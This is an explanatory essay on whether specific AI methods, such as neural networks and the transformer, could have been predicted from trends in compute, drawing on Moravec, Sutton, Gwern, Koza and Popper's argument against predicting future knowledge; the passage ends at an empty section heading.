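# Could specific AI methods have been predicted from general trends?

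## What it means to predict a method

Technology forecasting tries to predict which machines and techniques will exist, when they will appear and how well they will perform. In artificial intelligence (AI), forecasters have predicted quantities best. The amount of calculation used to train AI systems, the money companies spend on it and the scores systems reach on standard tests (benchmarks) have often grown at a steady rate for years, so extending the line gave roughly correct forecasts. A *general trend* is a measured quantity that changes regularly over years. A *method* is a technical way of building an AI system. It can be an architecture (the layout of the system's calculations), a training procedure, or a way of using the system after training. Since about 2010, a few methods have displaced most of their competitors, and people disagree about whether general trends gave any indication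 beforehand of which methods these would be.

Some of that disagreement is about the historical record. Clear definitions can remove much of the rest, which arises because people overstate or understate what forecasters predicted.

### When, what and by what method

A forecast about AI can cover when systems will reach some level of ability, what they will then be able to do, and what method they will use. *Persistent Forecasting of Disruptive Technologies* (US National Research Council, 2010) lists invention, timing and performance separately in its definition of technology forecasting, and a forecaster can get one right and another badly wrong. Most forecasts in other fields of technology concern performance, such as the speed of an aircraft or the number of transistors on a chip in a given year. As Wikipedia's *Technology forecasting* notes, such a forecast need not state how engineers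 will achieve that performance.

Forecasts of timing and ability are easy to confuse, because every date depends on a description of what will arrive. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review for the RAND Corporation by Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), cites a 2023 survey of AI researchers in which two similar-sounding descriptions received median dates 69 years apart: 2047 for machines that outperform humans at every task, and 2116 for the full automation of labour.

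Predicting a method is different from predicting what AI will be able to do or when. Someone could have named the right year for machines that write fluent essays without knowing how they would work, or described how they would work and been wrong about the date by thirty years. *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions* (Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh, 2014) sorts predictions about AI into dated milestones, conditional scenarios, plans, and general claims about the field. A plan is a claim that if people follow a certain route, they will reach a certain goal, such as building an AI by scanning a human brain and simulating the scan. This is close to predicting a method, but predicting a method means predicting which of several workable routes people will take. If brain simulation would work, the plan would be sound even if another technique produced AI twenty years earlier.

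### The technical ideas

*Compute* is the number of arithmetic operations used to train or run an AI system. According to *Trends in AI*, a running set of measurements by the research organisation Epoch AI, the compute behind the leading language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020 (90% interval fourfold to sixfold). That means it doubles every 5.2 months, and it has risen by a factor of about 10,000 over the whole period. Most of the growth comes from higher spending. Training costs rise about 3.5 times a year, while the performance a dollar buys in AI chips rises about 1.5 times a year, and multiplying the two gives roughly fivefold annual growth.

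None of these figures describes an architecture. Armstrong and colleagues class Moore's law, the long-running growth in the power of computer chips, as a non-causal model because people extrapolate it without understanding what drives it. Sarma and colleagues make the common argument that extrapolation assumes continuity and so cannot predict breakthroughs or plateaus. A trend can still carry some information about methods. A forecaster who expects compute to become ten thousand times more plentiful has a reason to favour methods that can use it. People disagree about how far this narrows the range of likely methods.

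A *neural network* is a program made of many simple units, each of which multiplies its inputs by adjustable numbers (weights), adds up the results and passes on a signal. The network learns its weights, starting from random values. It makes a prediction on a training example, and a formula measures the error. *Gradient descent* then calculates whether slightly increasing each weight would raise or lower the error, and moves each weight a small step in the direction that lowers it. In symbols, a weight *w* becomes *w* − *η* × (∂error/∂*w*), where *η* sets the size of the step. Repeating this over many examples produces networks that recognise faces or translate Finnish.

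*Attention* is an operation in some neural networks that process sequences, such as the words of a sentence. For each word, the network computes a score against every other word, converts the scores into shares that add up to one, and builds a new representation of the word by mixing the others in those proportions. In "Maria put the key in the drawer and locked it", a well-trained network can give "drawer" a large share when it processes "it". Earlier sequence models processed one word at a time and kept a running summary, and by the mid-2010s some also used attention. The *transformer*, an architecture that researchers at Google published in 2017, dropped the running summary and used attention to relate the words to one another. Almost all of today's large language models descend from it, including *reasoning models*, which developers train to write out long intermediate steps before answering.

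A *diffusion model* generates images, sound or other data. In training, a program adds a known amount of random noise to a real picture, and the network learns to estimate the noise that was added. To make a new picture, the trained network starts from pure noise and removes a little at a time. Diffusion is a training and generation procedure, and the network that estimates the noise can be a transformer, so the two methods do not compete. A forecaster who predicts which method will win must therefore specify which part of the system the prediction is about.

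A *scaling law* is a fitted formula that gives a model's error as a function of its size, data or compute. The simplest form is error = *a* × *C*^(−*b*), where *C* is compute and researchers fit the constants *a* and *b* to experiments. For example, if *b* is 0.05, each doubling of compute cuts the error by about 3.4%, and a fivefold increase cuts it by about 8%. Such laws have held across several factors of ten in compute, but they are of limited use for choosing a method because the constants are specific to the method measured. An engineer who has built two architectures can fit a curve to each and predict which will have the lower error at a larger scale, but can't do this for an architecture nobody has built, because there are no measurements to fit.

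### Levels of specificity

A forecast's *level of specificity* is how narrowly it describes a method. Suppose someone in 2010 had forecast what the most accurate published machine translation systems would be like in 2020. The table shows four versions of that forecast, one at each level.

| Level | The forecast made in 2010 | What would have proved it wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Broad approach | The systems will learn from examples | Rules that linguists write by hand |
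| Method family | They will be neural networks trained by gradient descent | Statistical tables of matching phrases |
| Type of architecture | They will be sequence models that rely on attention | Networks that carry a running summary and use no attention |
| One published design | They will be transformers, in the form published in 2017 | Any other attention-based design |

All four forecasts would have come true, but some would have been better than others. By 2010 the leading translation systems already learned from examples, so the broadest forecast predicted only that this would continue. Forecasting neural networks meant predicting that they would replace the systems then in use. Nobody in 2010 could have made the last forecast as worded, because the transformer had not yet been designed or named. A forecaster would have had to describe how it works (the view that this amounts to inventing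 it is discussed later).

Each description includes the one below it. Every transformer is an attention-based model, every model on the third line is a neural network, and every neural network learns from examples. A consistent forecaster must therefore give each line no more probability than the line above it, and usually much less. Someone who predicted neural networks deserves credit for predicting that family of methods, but not yet for predicting attention. Similarly, a failure to predict the transformer does not show that the trends gave no indication of neural networks. Both mistakes are common in arguments about this subject, with the first overstating how predictable methods were and the second understating it.

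### What a forecast needs in order to count

A forecast of a method needs a date, because nearly any technique may succeed eventually, and a description that could turn out wrong. Armstrong and colleagues count every falsifiable statement about future AI as a prediction, reasoning that people who believe a real prediction expect different outcomes from people who don't. One of their problem cases is a forecast of an AI "Omega point" in 2040. The date is clear, but readers have to study the forecaster's paper to find out what would count as an Omega point.

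A prediction also needs a probability and a list of the alternatives the forecaster chose from. Older forecasts seldom include these. In *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, a study for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, Muehlhauser (2019) tried to measure the accuracy of forecasts made for ten or more years ahead, but learned little of value. Many forecasts were too imprecise to judge, and for others the facts needed to check them were hard to find. Forecasters had rarely put numbers on their confidence, and most forecasts had no baseline for comparison, so nobody could tell a hard forecast from an easy one.

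Forecasts of AI methods have the same gaps, including some that now look good. *2019 News*, the yearly summary on the website Gwern.net, argued that general intelligence could come from training a very large number of simple units for a long time on a wide variety of tasks, without hand-designed specialised modules. It named a rival approach, Bayesian program synthesis, in which a system searches for short programs that explain its data. This was a definite claim about a family of methods, and evidence from the next few years favoured it, but it had no date or probability. A writer who gave it a 55% chance against a single rival could have published the same sentence as one who gave it 90%, though they would deserve very different amounts of credit.

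### Scoring a forecast

A simple formula says how much credit. Let *p* be the probability that the forecaster gave to the method that won, and *b* the *base rate*, the probability that the method would have had by chance or from someone with no special knowledge. Then

gain = log₂(*p* / *b*),

measured in bits. A forecaster who gave the winner twice its base rate gains one bit. One who merely matched the base rate gains nothing, and one who went below it loses.

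In an invented example, ten method families each have a base rate of 0.1. A forecaster gives the winning family a probability of 0.3, so she gains log₂(0.3/0.1) ≈ 1.58 bits. That family contains twenty architectures with equal shares, so each has a base rate of 0.05 given that the family wins. She also gives the winning architecture a probability of 0.05 under that condition, so she gains log₂(0.05/0.05) = 0 bits at this level.

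The two gains can be added because the second pair of probabilities is conditional on the family winning. Her probability for the exact outcome was 0.3 × 0.05 = 0.015, compared with 0.1 × 0.05 = 0.005 by chance. The ratio is still three and the total gain is still 1.58 bits, so all of her foresight was about the family.

The formula also penalizes overconfidence. If she puts 0.3 on one family, she has 0.7 left for the other nine, or about 0.078 each, and she loses 0.36 bits if one of those wins. If her favourite's true chance is 0.3, she gains 0.22 bits on average, but if it is 0.1, she loses 0.17. The formula is a *proper* scoring rule, meaning that people do best by stating what they believe. A single good result is still weak evidence of skill, because a forecaster who picked her favourite at random and gave it 0.3 would gain the same 1.58 bits one time in ten.

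The score therefore depends heavily on the base rate. If only two families had been serious contenders, at 0.5 each, the same forecast of 0.3 would have lost her 0.74 bits. Metaculus, a website where people post forecasts and receive scores, has used two scoring methods. Its older tournament score took the natural logarithm of a forecast divided by the other users' median forecast. Its newer Baseline score compares a forecast with a flat prior, which gives every outcome the same probability, as in the example of the ten families. Metaculus describes the flat prior as pretty easy to beat. A forecaster who beats it shows that the outcome was to some degree foreseeable, but she has to beat the median to show that she saw more than her peers did. The fairest base rate for measuring what a *trend* contributed would be the forecast of an equally informed person who had not looked at the trend,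 but such a forecast is rarely available. Anyone reconstructing one has to use records from the time, because people who know the winner tend to overestimate how obvious it was.

### What depends on the answer

The National Research Council judges a forecast by whether decisions based on it turn out better than they would have without it. In AI, the decision is often where to direct research on systems that nobody has built yet. In November 2016, Paul Christiano, a researcher on AI alignment (the problem of getting AI systems to pursue what people want), argued for focusing this research on known methods. He thought there was a more than 10% chance of "prosaic" general intelligence, meaning human-level AI that involves no fundamentally new ideas about how intelligence works. He thought this was enough to justify the focus because researchers could start work immediately, and because powerful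 AI was most likely to use known methods if it came soon, when early work would matter most. Some researchers, especially at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, held that aligning such systems was probably infeasible and that safety would require a much deeper understanding of intelligence. Christiano replied that nobody had a rigorous argument for this view, and that proving it would itself be valuable.

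Christiano also argued that there is a limit to how much knowing the details in advance would help. Even if every possible design needed its own approach to alignment, knowing the right design would speed up the work by at most one divided by the probability of the most likely design. If that probability is 0.25, a researcher who works only on that design already gets a quarter of the benefit on average, so knowing the right one would speed up the work by at most a factor of four. This limit rises quickly as the probability falls, so the argument is strongest when a forecaster can assign substantial probability to one family of methods. Christiano believed that this had long been possible. He guessed that someone in 1990, if forced to describe a concrete way that general intelligence might work, could easily have put 10 to 20% on the same cluster of methods. He made this estimate in hindsight,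 twenty-six years later, and its value depends on whether anyone in 1990 had grounds for it.

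## The view that rising compute pointed to learned neural networks

Christiano's guess about 1990 assumes that someone at the time had a reason to favour neural networks. The reason usually given is the falling price of compute. On this view, a forecaster only had to ask which methods would gain most if computers became a million times more powerful, and didn't have to imagine attention or any other mechanism. The price trend was public and had been fairly regular for decades, so anyone could have made this inference if it is sound.

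### The inference

The argument has four premises:

1. The price of a given amount of compute falls by a roughly constant factor each year and will go on falling.
2. Methods that turn extra compute into better results eventually overtake methods that depend on what their designers know.
3. Learning from data and searching through possibilities both turn extra compute into better results.
4. A brain is a network of fairly simple units that change with experience, so a network of that kind can be intelligent.

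Falling computing prices would favour any method that learns or searches. Only the example of the brain points to neural networks in particular. It shows that such a network can work, but not that engineers will find it the easiest thing to build.

The second premise is a claim about rates of improvement, which can be expressed as error = *a* × *C*^(−*b*). In an invented example, let *C* = 1 be the compute a laboratory can afford today. A hand-built system has an error of 20% × *C*^(−0.02), and a system that learns has an error of 40% × *C*^(−0.10). Today the learning system makes twice as many mistakes. The two errors are equal when *C*^0.08 = 2, or *C* = 2^12.5, which is about 5,800. If affordable compute doubles every year, the learning system takes the lead after twelve and a half years. If its exponent *b* is 0.06 instead of 0.10, that takes 25 years. A forecaster can work out how fast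 *C* grows from the price trend, but not the exponents, which she needs to predict which method will lead and when.

### What Moravec predicted

Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, argued from the 1970s on that compute was important to AI, when the standard view in the field was that existing computers were fast enough. In *The Role of RAW POWER in INTELLIGENCE*, Moravec (1976) pointed out that octopuses, birds and mammals had evolved their abilities largely separately, and concluded that intelligence might be easier to build than people assumed. He calculated that existing computers were about a million times weaker than an intelligent nervous system, and argued that researchers were therefore spending their effort on shortcuts that might not exist. He compared them to people trying to design an aeroplane without an adequate engine, and wrote that "with enough power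 anything will fly."

John McCarthy, a founder of AI and Moravec's adviser, doubted that existing ideas would be sure to produce human-level intelligence even with a billion times more computing power (McCarthy, 1976, *Comments on "The Role of RAW POWER in INTELLIGENCE" by Hans Moravec*). But he allowed that the shortest path might well include Moravec's millionfold increase. He also called it a fallacy to argue for neural nets on the grounds that animals have them, because evolution can't reach every design an engineer can. He admitted that he might have misread Moravec, and he probably had, since Moravec was comparing nerve cells with hormones as ways for an animal to carry signals and recommended nothing to engineers. The objection still applies to anyone who does use the brain to choose a method.

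Moravec revised his figures several times.

| Year of estimate | Operations per second to match a brain | When, and in what machine |
|---|---|---|
| 1974 | 1 trillion | In about ten years, with a programme on the scale of Apollo |
| 1988 | 10 trillion | A $10 million supercomputer before 2010, a $1,000 personal computer by 2030 |
| 1998 | 100 trillion | Home computers before 2030 |

The 1988 line comes from Moravec's book *Mind Children*. In *Robot Predictions Evolution*, Moravec (2004) remembered it differently, as a $10,000 computer by about 2020 or 2030, which is one reason to check forecasts against the original.

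The last estimate is based on the retina, the part of the nervous system that engineers could best compare with a program. *When will computer hardware match the human brain?* (Moravec, 1998) estimated that a robot vision program needs about 100 instructions to detect one edge or movement. The retina makes a million such detections ten times a second, so matching it takes a billion instructions a second, or 1,000 MIPS (million instructions per second). The brain is about 100,000 times as large as the retina, so matching the whole brain takes about 100 million MIPS.

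This estimate of the brain's computing power is rough, but errors in it have only a small effect on the predicted date. If compute per dollar doubles every year, a tenfold error moves the date by log₂(10), or about 3.3 years. Anders Sandberg, commenting alongside Hanson (1998) in *Peer Commentary on Moravec's Paper*, counted signals between groups of neurons and got a figure a hundred times higher, which would have delayed the arrival by less than seven years. The hardware forecast has turned out well. In 2022 Nvidia launched a $1,599 graphics card that performs about 80 trillion arithmetic operations a second. The comparison is loose, because Moravec was counting the instructions of general-purpose computers, while a graphics chip is fast only at work that splits into many similar steps. Whether matching hardware implies matching intelligence is a separate question, and Eliezer Yudkowsky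 has called that step of the argument wrong.

Moravec expected learning to replace hand-written rules as computers grew. His evidence was that the best programs at 1 MIPS were hand-crafted, while programs at 100 MIPS had too many parameters for programmers to set, and learning procedures set them better. Programs that read printed text had already made this change. Around 1990, on computers of about 10 MIPS, they used hand-made detectors for parts of letters and learned very little. Above 100 MIPS they learned unusual typefaces from examples, and by 1998 the best ones learned everything from data. Speech recognition had followed a similar path. Moravec also described large computers "at the factory", perhaps a thousand times more powerful than the one in a robot, which would process big training sets and produce settings to be copied into every machine. Companies make and distribute language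 models in a fairly similar way today.

Moravec did not expect the trained system to be a neural network. In a reply to Sandberg in the *Peer Commentary*, he wrote that forms of control and learning "more situation-specialized than neural nets" seemed much superior for robots. He reasoned that the brain has to use shallow masses of very slow components, while robots have fast serial processors and don't share that limit. His own experience with parallel hardware supported this view. In 1992 he had tried half a dozen ways of running a robot mapping program on the Connection Machine, a computer with 4,096 small processors, and never got more than about 40 MIPS out of it, twice the power of his desktop computer. Later growth in compute came largely from chips with thousands of small processors, which suit neural networks very well. Moravec was right about the amount of compute but wrong about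 the kind of hardware that would supply it, and his opinion of neural networks depended on that second prediction.

*Robots, Re-Evolving Mind* (Moravec, 2000), published two years later, shows what he expected instead. It describes four generations of robots. The first, perhaps by 2010, would run explicit programs on 5,000 MIPS. At 100,000 MIPS, robots would learn from reward and punishment signals sent by purpose-built "conditioning modules". At 5 million MIPS, they would rehearse actions in a simulator of physical, cultural and psychological facts, which thousands of programmers would help to build. At 100 million MIPS, engineers would add traditional reasoning programs. The robots in this plan do a lot of learning, but people design their main parts and their reasoning is symbolic. Moravec also got the order wrong, since computers wrote good essays and proved theorems before anyone could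 buy a general-purpose household robot.

Moravec's main argument did not depend on a particular method, because he expected trial and error to find one. In the *Peer Commentary* he sketched a model in which 1,000 researchers each have a 100-MIPS computer and the price of compute halves every year. Each researcher has 100 million MIPS by year 20. If the funder dismisses all but ten and spends the savings on supercomputers, those ten reach the same power by year 14. Moravec doubted that ten people could make enough attempts in that time, since many contributions depend on luck, which depends on "having enough lottery tickets".

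### Legg and Schmidhuber

Shane Legg, who co-founded the AI company DeepMind in 2010, said in 2011 that he saw a 50% chance of human-level machine intelligence by 2028. He was forecasting timing and ability, not method, so his forecast could prove correct even if the machine used no neural networks.

Jürgen Schmidhuber came closer to a claim about method. He had worked on neural networks through the years when most of the field ignored them, and in 2010 he and his colleagues reported a record low error of 0.35% on a standard test of handwritten digits. They had trained an ordinary network with many layers by the ordinary procedure, and they credited the result to the network's size, to extra training images made by distorting the originals, and to graphics cards that made the training fast. The paper was direct evidence that a lack of compute had held the old method back, and it came two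 years before AlexNet, the image recognition network that persuaded most researchers. But Schmidhuber had already backed neural networks for more than twenty years, so his being right doesn't show that the price of compute pointed to them over other methods.

### Sutton and Gwern, after the success

The best-known statement of the view is *The Bitter Lesson*, a short essay published in March 2019, after neural networks had already become dominant. Its author was Rich Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning (training a system by rewarding good results). *2019 News* called it the year's most discussed editorial on the subject. Sutton used chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision as his examples. He argued that researchers in each field had built human knowledge of the problem into their systems, which helped for a while, but that learning and search, general methods that made use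 of growing compute, eventually worked better.

Sutton chose his four cases after he knew how they had ended, and the same method did not succeed in all of them. Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat the world chess champion in 1997, examined 200 million positions a second on special chips. According to Moravec, its builders credited this speed together with a database of openings and endings and scoring rules tuned with the help of grandmasters. Someone who drew Sutton's lesson in 1997 from the most famous success of the day would have recommended more search. The roboticist Rodney Brooks replied to Sutton within days that human knowledge had moved rather than disappeared. For example, people designed the structure of image recognition networks so that an object would be treated as the same wherever it appeared in the picture. If Brooks is right, a forecaster who accepts Sutton's lesson still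 has to work out which knowledge to build into the network, and can't infer that from the price of compute.

Gwern, the pseudonymous writer whose website published *2019 News*, gave the view its most ambitious form after OpenAI announced the language model GPT-3 in May 2020. In *The Scaling Hypothesis*, he gave that name to his earlier claim that simple units, trained at a very large scale, could reach general intelligence. He credited the idea to a few early neural network researchers and said that dates like Moravec's were holding up. GPT-3 had 175 billion adjustable weights, 117 times as many as its predecessor, and a design that Gwern called obsolete. It could learn a new task from a few examples in its input, although nobody had designed it to.

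The hypothesis explained successes that had already happened in image recognition and translation, but for anything larger than GPT-3 it was a forecast, and an unpopular one. In *Scaling Hypothesis Revisited*, Gwern recalled that the consensus at the time was that the GPT-3 paper was disappointing, since making the model more than a hundred times larger had improved its results only moderately on the usual tests. He was surprised himself, because he had expected the gains from size to be fading by about 100 billion weights, although OpenAI's published scaling laws implied otherwise. Those laws were more accurate than his general impression of the field, but they were specific to one method, and researchers could derive them only because they already had that method.

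### Other methods that used more compute

The main objection to this view is that cheap compute helped every method that could use it, so the trend alone can't have shown which one would succeed. Part of this objection was in print by 1998. Wlodzislaw Duch, commenting on Moravec's paper, recalled that the "fifth generation" AI project had advertised how many logical inferences its machines would perform each second, and that not much had come of it. The project had a general method, logic, and a great deal of computing power.

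Hanson raised a subtler problem with Moravec's examples of progress keeping pace with hardware, which were chess, image analysis, speech and handwriting. Many AI researchers had avoided these fields because they looked limited by computing power, and had chosen fields that looked limited by how much a program knows. Moravec had therefore shown only that compute matters in fields where everyone already agreed it did. Moravec answered that intuition needs both trillions of operations a second and terabytes of accumulated knowledge, and Hanson asked whether faster computers would help supply the knowledge. Moravec hoped that a commercial robot industry would gather it. Much of it came instead from text on the internet, which GPT-3 learned from by predicting the next fragment. Compute turned out to be a way of acquiring knowledge, which favours Moravec, but neither man named the source or the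 training task.

The fairest test of the objection is genetic programming, which the computer scientist John Koza developed from the late 1980s. It starts with a population of random computer programs, runs each on a problem, and scores the results. It then copies the better programs and makes new ones by swapping pieces between them and altering a few at random. It repeats this cycle, often for many generations. A faster computer can run more programs for longer, so the method can use as much compute as is available.

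Everything in the four premises that supports neural networks also supports genetic programming. Koza explicitly made the compute argument for it. His 2010 review, *Human-competitive results produced by genetic programming*, counted at least 76 results that rivalled human work, in fields such as electrical circuits, antennas and lenses. He observed that the number and complexity of the results had risen broadly in step with computing power, and he predicted that Moore's law and parallel computing would bring more, and more impressive, results. Genetic programming also had as good an existence proof as neural networks did, because natural selection had produced the brain.

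Koza's prediction partly held up. Researchers went on publishing such results, and the method is still useful for tasks like finding an equation that fits a set of data. But it never came close to leading in vision, language or Go, where the best systems used neural networks trained by gradient descent. Evolutionary search has since had some success in a supporting role. In Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve (2025), for example, a language model proposes changes to programs and selection keeps the better ones.

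Defenders of the view can answer that Koza's method used compute less efficiently. Genetic programming gets one score for each program it runs, while gradient descent gets a separate slope for every weight. Calculating all the slopes takes only about twice as much compute as running the network once, so a network with a million weights gets a million slopes for roughly the compute of three runs. The premise about compute should then be that the method that improves most per operation will win, and by that standard neural networks should have been the favourite.

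This is a good explanation, and the mathematics behind it was well known by 1990. But many researchers expected gradient descent to get stuck in poor solutions, and the theory of the time seemed to support them. In a comment on a post by the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, the machine learning theorist Misha Belkin wrote that in 2010 people thought they understood learning theory reasonably well, and that it suggested such progress should have been impossible with any method in the foreseeable future. Aaronson wrote in *On being wrong about AI* that even with hindsight he knew of no principle by which he should have predicted what happened. He also remembered thinking in 2014 that someone could build a much better chatbot by training it on all the text on the internet, and assuming that the experts had a good reason for not trying. People learned how efficient gradient descent is in very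 large networks by building them.

### Which graph to believe

In *Why Was Deep Learning a Surprise*, a draft from about 2019, Gwern asked himself the same question as Aaronson: "what graph should I have believed, or if it didn't exist, why not?" He was usually willing to believe a trend line, but he had ignored neural networks for years and could not recall ever seeing a performance graph for them.

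He answers that the graph could not have existed in time. While compute and data are scarce, researchers can always get better results by building in knowledge of the problem. The systems with the most built-in knowledge often gain the least from extra compute, but nobody can afford the larger experiments that would show this. General methods therefore look worst early on. They lose out on money and researchers, and the lack of research makes them look even worse. This continues until computers are so cheap that a few enthusiasts can run all the failed experiments on almost no budget. AlexNet fits this description well, since its makers trained it on two gaming graphics cards.

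Gwern thought the trap was unavoidable. He argued that researchers with the right techniques could have produced impressive demonstrations on supercomputers quite a few years earlier, but that finding those techniques required running many failed prototypes on the same expensive machines. He also thought that inventing the main training procedure in the 1950s would have changed little, because there was so little to train. These counterfactual claims are very hard to check, but Moravec's figures support the part about money. He found that general computer power grew a hundred-thousandfold between 1960 and 1990, while the power available to a typical AI program stayed at about 1 MIPS because laboratories kept buying cheaper machines. A graph of AI performance over those thirty years would have reflected laboratory budgets as much as the merits of any method.

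Gwern's account is a persuasive excuse for people who ignored neural networks, but it considerably weakens the claim that the trend pointed to them, because it implies that the performance evidence for neural networks was missing when a forecaster would have needed it. The account also fits every neglected method equally well. In 2010 a supporter of genetic programming could have said that his method was general, looked poor because compute was scarce, and would win once computers were cheap enough. A forecaster who accepted Gwern's account in 2010 would have had a reason to distrust the leading methods but no reason to prefer one neglected method to another.

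Gwern may have overstated how little evidence was available. A researcher can measure the slopes of two curves before they cross. In the invented example, ten times more compute would cut the learning system's error from 40% to about 32%, but the hand-built system's only from 20% to about 19%. She could then extend both lines to the crossing, but that would mean extrapolating across nearly three more factors of ten in compute, and few people would have funded a project on that basis.

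Some graphs of this kind did exist. Gwern himself mentions work by Banko and Brill from 2001. They trained several learning programs to choose between easily confused words, on up to a billion words of text, and accuracy was still rising at sizes far beyond what researchers normally used. That was good evidence for learning from more data, but not for deep neural networks in particular. In 2017, Koehn and Knowles did graph different families of methods against each other, and found that neural translation was worse than the older statistical kind with little training text and better with a lot. The curves crossed, as they should if the view is right, but by then companies had already switched to neural translation.

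### How specific a forecast the trend supported

The view is right about the broad approach. Moravec predicted in 1998 that learning would take over from hand-written rules as computers became more powerful. He gave a reason and evidence from several fields, and he turned out to be right. The outcome was still uncertain when he made the prediction, though by 2010 it was a safe one to make.

The view only partly predicts the method family, and the scoring formula gives an idea of how much. Suppose a forecaster in the 1990s listed ten families, each with a base rate of 0.1, and decided that four of them could make good use of much more compute: neural networks, tree search, genetic programming and statistical models. If she trusted the trend completely, she would rule out the other six and give each of these four 0.25, gaining log₂(0.25/0.1) ≈ 1.3 bits when neural networks won. If the example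 of the brain persuaded her to raise neural networks to 0.4, she would gain 2 bits. Had she been certain of neural networks, she would have gained 3.3 bits. The numbers are invented, but 2 bits seems about the most that the trend and the brain could have justified together, and that would make Christiano's 10 to 20% for 1990 reasonable. Moravec, who knew the trend better than almost anyone, would have scored worse on robots, because he thought more specialised methods were superior.

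The trend in compute didn't indicate which type of architecture people would use, and the view's strongest supporters hardly claim that it did. In 2020 Gwern suggested that attention might not be necessary at a large enough scale, because networks that simply connect every unit in one layer to every unit in the next were doing surprisingly well on many tasks. If scale makes the choice of architecture unimportant, people can't predict that choice from a trend in scale.

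## The view that a method cannot be foreseen without inventing it

A few philosophers argue that logic rules out fully predicting a new method, however good the evidence. A forecaster would have to describe the method fully, and anyone who can do that has already invented it. The argument works for complete descriptions, but it is much weaker against the partial ones that forecasters normally give.

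### Popper's argument

The philosopher Karl Popper set out the argument in 1957, in the preface to *The Poverty of Historicism*. His target was *historicism*, by which he meant any theory that claims to find laws of history and to foretell its course from them, as Marx's did. The argument has five steps:

1. The growth of human knowledge strongly influences the course of history.
2. Nobody can predict the future growth of scientific knowledge by rational or scientific methods.
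3. Therefore nobody can predict the future course of history.
4. Therefore there can be no theory of history that makes predictions as theoretical physics does.
5. Therefore historicism has a mistaken aim, and it collapses.

McDonough (2021), in *Popper’s Argument against Spengler’s “Historicism”*, points out that only the first two steps are premises. He illustrates the third with Malthus, who predicted mass starvation from population growth and the supply of resources. Malthus had extrapolated a general trend, but he could not have known what people would later learn about producing food, and new methods made his forecast wrong.

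For AI methods, the second step matters most because a new method is itself new knowledge. Popper found this step convincing even without a proof, because if knowledge grows at all, "we cannot anticipate today what we shall know only tomorrow". In an example from *Can we predict the future course of history?*, a blog post on the preface, if someone in 1957 had had a clear idea of the internet and how it would work, the internet would already have been part of the knowledge of 1957.

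Popper said he also had a formal proof that no scientific predictor, human or machine, can predict its own future results by scientific methods. He published it in *The Open Universe* in 1982. Suppose a computer tries on Monday to work out everything it will have concluded by Friday. It has to go through all the reasoning that leads to Friday's conclusions, including any effect of the prediction itself, and it can't do this faster than it reasons, so the answer comes too late to be a prediction. A faster computer might simulate the first one and finish on Tuesday, but Popper applied the argument to groups of predictors as well. Neither the two computers together nor a whole society can predict what the group itself will know.

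This proof does not rule out predicting some features of a result. Before multiplying 7,853 by 4,127, a computer can establish that the answer has eight digits and ends in 1, which takes a fraction of the work needed to get the full answer, 32,409,331. A forecast that the best translation systems of 2020 would be neural networks is a prediction of this sort, since it gives only one property of the systems.

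Popper accepted predictions that certain developments will follow under certain conditions, such as those economists make. He ruled out historical predictions only as far as the growth of knowledge affects their subject. Elsewhere in the book he distinguished laws from trends, which last only as long as the conditions that produce them. A forecaster who extends a trend therefore has to know what those conditions are and whether they will continue. This applies to everyone who extrapolates trends in compute, whether or not Popper's logical argument succeeds.

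### Two replies

Mises Wire's *Popper and the Course of History* objects that Popper's second step is true only by definition. If "future knowledge" means knowledge that nobody has yet, then nobody has it now. People might still predict correctly what later generations will accept as knowledge, but those predictions wouldn't count as future knowledge under this definition. The article compares Popper to a professor who tells his class that they will get some exam questions wrong, because they can't know the right answer to a question when they don't know it. His reason is true, but it doesn't show that the exam contains any questions whose answers they don't know.

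I would be hard to defend Popper's short version against this.

 

The article also concedes that people in the past failed to anticipate an enormous amount of later knowledge, and that such failures will probably continue. Without the logical claim, how much people can foresee is a question of fact, and the answer may differ between fields.

Herbert Marcuse, reviewing the book in 1959 in *Historical Laws*, thought Popper had announced the collapse of historicism too early. He argued that scientific knowledge changes history only once a society accepts it, and that a society accepts knowledge that suits its needs and abilities. Those needs and abilities develop in ways that people can observe and project. This reply addresses adoption rather than discovery, but adoption is a large part of what happened in AI. Researchers knew how to train neural networks for decades before companies used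 them widely, and that wide use depended partly on hardware and data, which people could measure.

### MacIntyre's wheel

In *After Virtue* (1981), Alasdair MacIntyre illustrated the argument with an example he credited to Popper. Two people are talking in the Old Stone Age, and one predicts that somebody will invent the wheel within ten years. The other asks what a wheel is. The first describes a rim, spokes, a hub and perhaps an axle, then realises that nobody is going to invent the wheel, because he has just invented it. MacIntyre concluded that predicting an invention requires saying what it is, which amounts to inventing it. He applied this to radically new concepts, where the idea itself is the main achievement.

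The speaker could have made a less specific prediction. "Someone will find a way to move heavy loads without dragging them" states a function without describing a wheel. "The load will travel on something round that rolls" is more specific but still omits the hard part, which, according to Scientific American's *Why It Took So Long to Invent the Wheel*, was connecting a stationary platform to a rolling cylinder. People managed this only around 3500 BC, when they were already casting alloys and building canals. Someone who predicted rolling transport a thousand years earlier would have been right about something important without inventing the wheel.

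A method can also be described completely before anyone knows whether it works. After MacIntyre's speaker has described the wheel, neither person knows whether it will carry a load. A forecaster can likewise describe an untested design and give it a 5% chance of working, and people find out later whether it does. If the test needs little compute, somebody will probably run it soon, and the forecast will have been useful only briefly. If the test needs more compute than anyone has, the description may come decades before the result. Large neural networks were in roughly this position in 1990.

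MacIntyre's argument therefore doesn't apply to a choice among methods that people have already described. The forecaster's problem there is too many candidates. In an invented example, the next leading architecture will combine three of twenty known components. There are 1,140 possible combinations, and a computer can easily list them all. If she has no reason to prefer any of them, each gets a probability of less than 0.1%. If evidence about hardware lets her rule out ten components, 120 combinations remain, and her forecast scores log₂(1,140/120) ≈ 3.2 bits better if the leading architecture is one of them. She then knows a good deal about the architecture, but not enough to name it.

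Rescher (2012) argues in *The problem of future knowledge* that future knowledge will be largely inscrutable to people today, but he allows for this kind of partial foresight. In his account, more detailed predictions are less secure, so people may be able to predict that science will solve a problem without being able to say how.

Rescher also makes the stronger claim that earlier scientists often lack the concepts to even understand a later discovery. Aristotle could not have understood modern genetics. This was much less of a problem for the transformer, because a neural network researcher in 1990 already knew about weighted averages, matrix multiplication and gradient descent, and could have followed an explanation of how the transformer combines them. It may have been more of a problem for diffusion models, whose central idea came from physics.

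### Television, described in 1908

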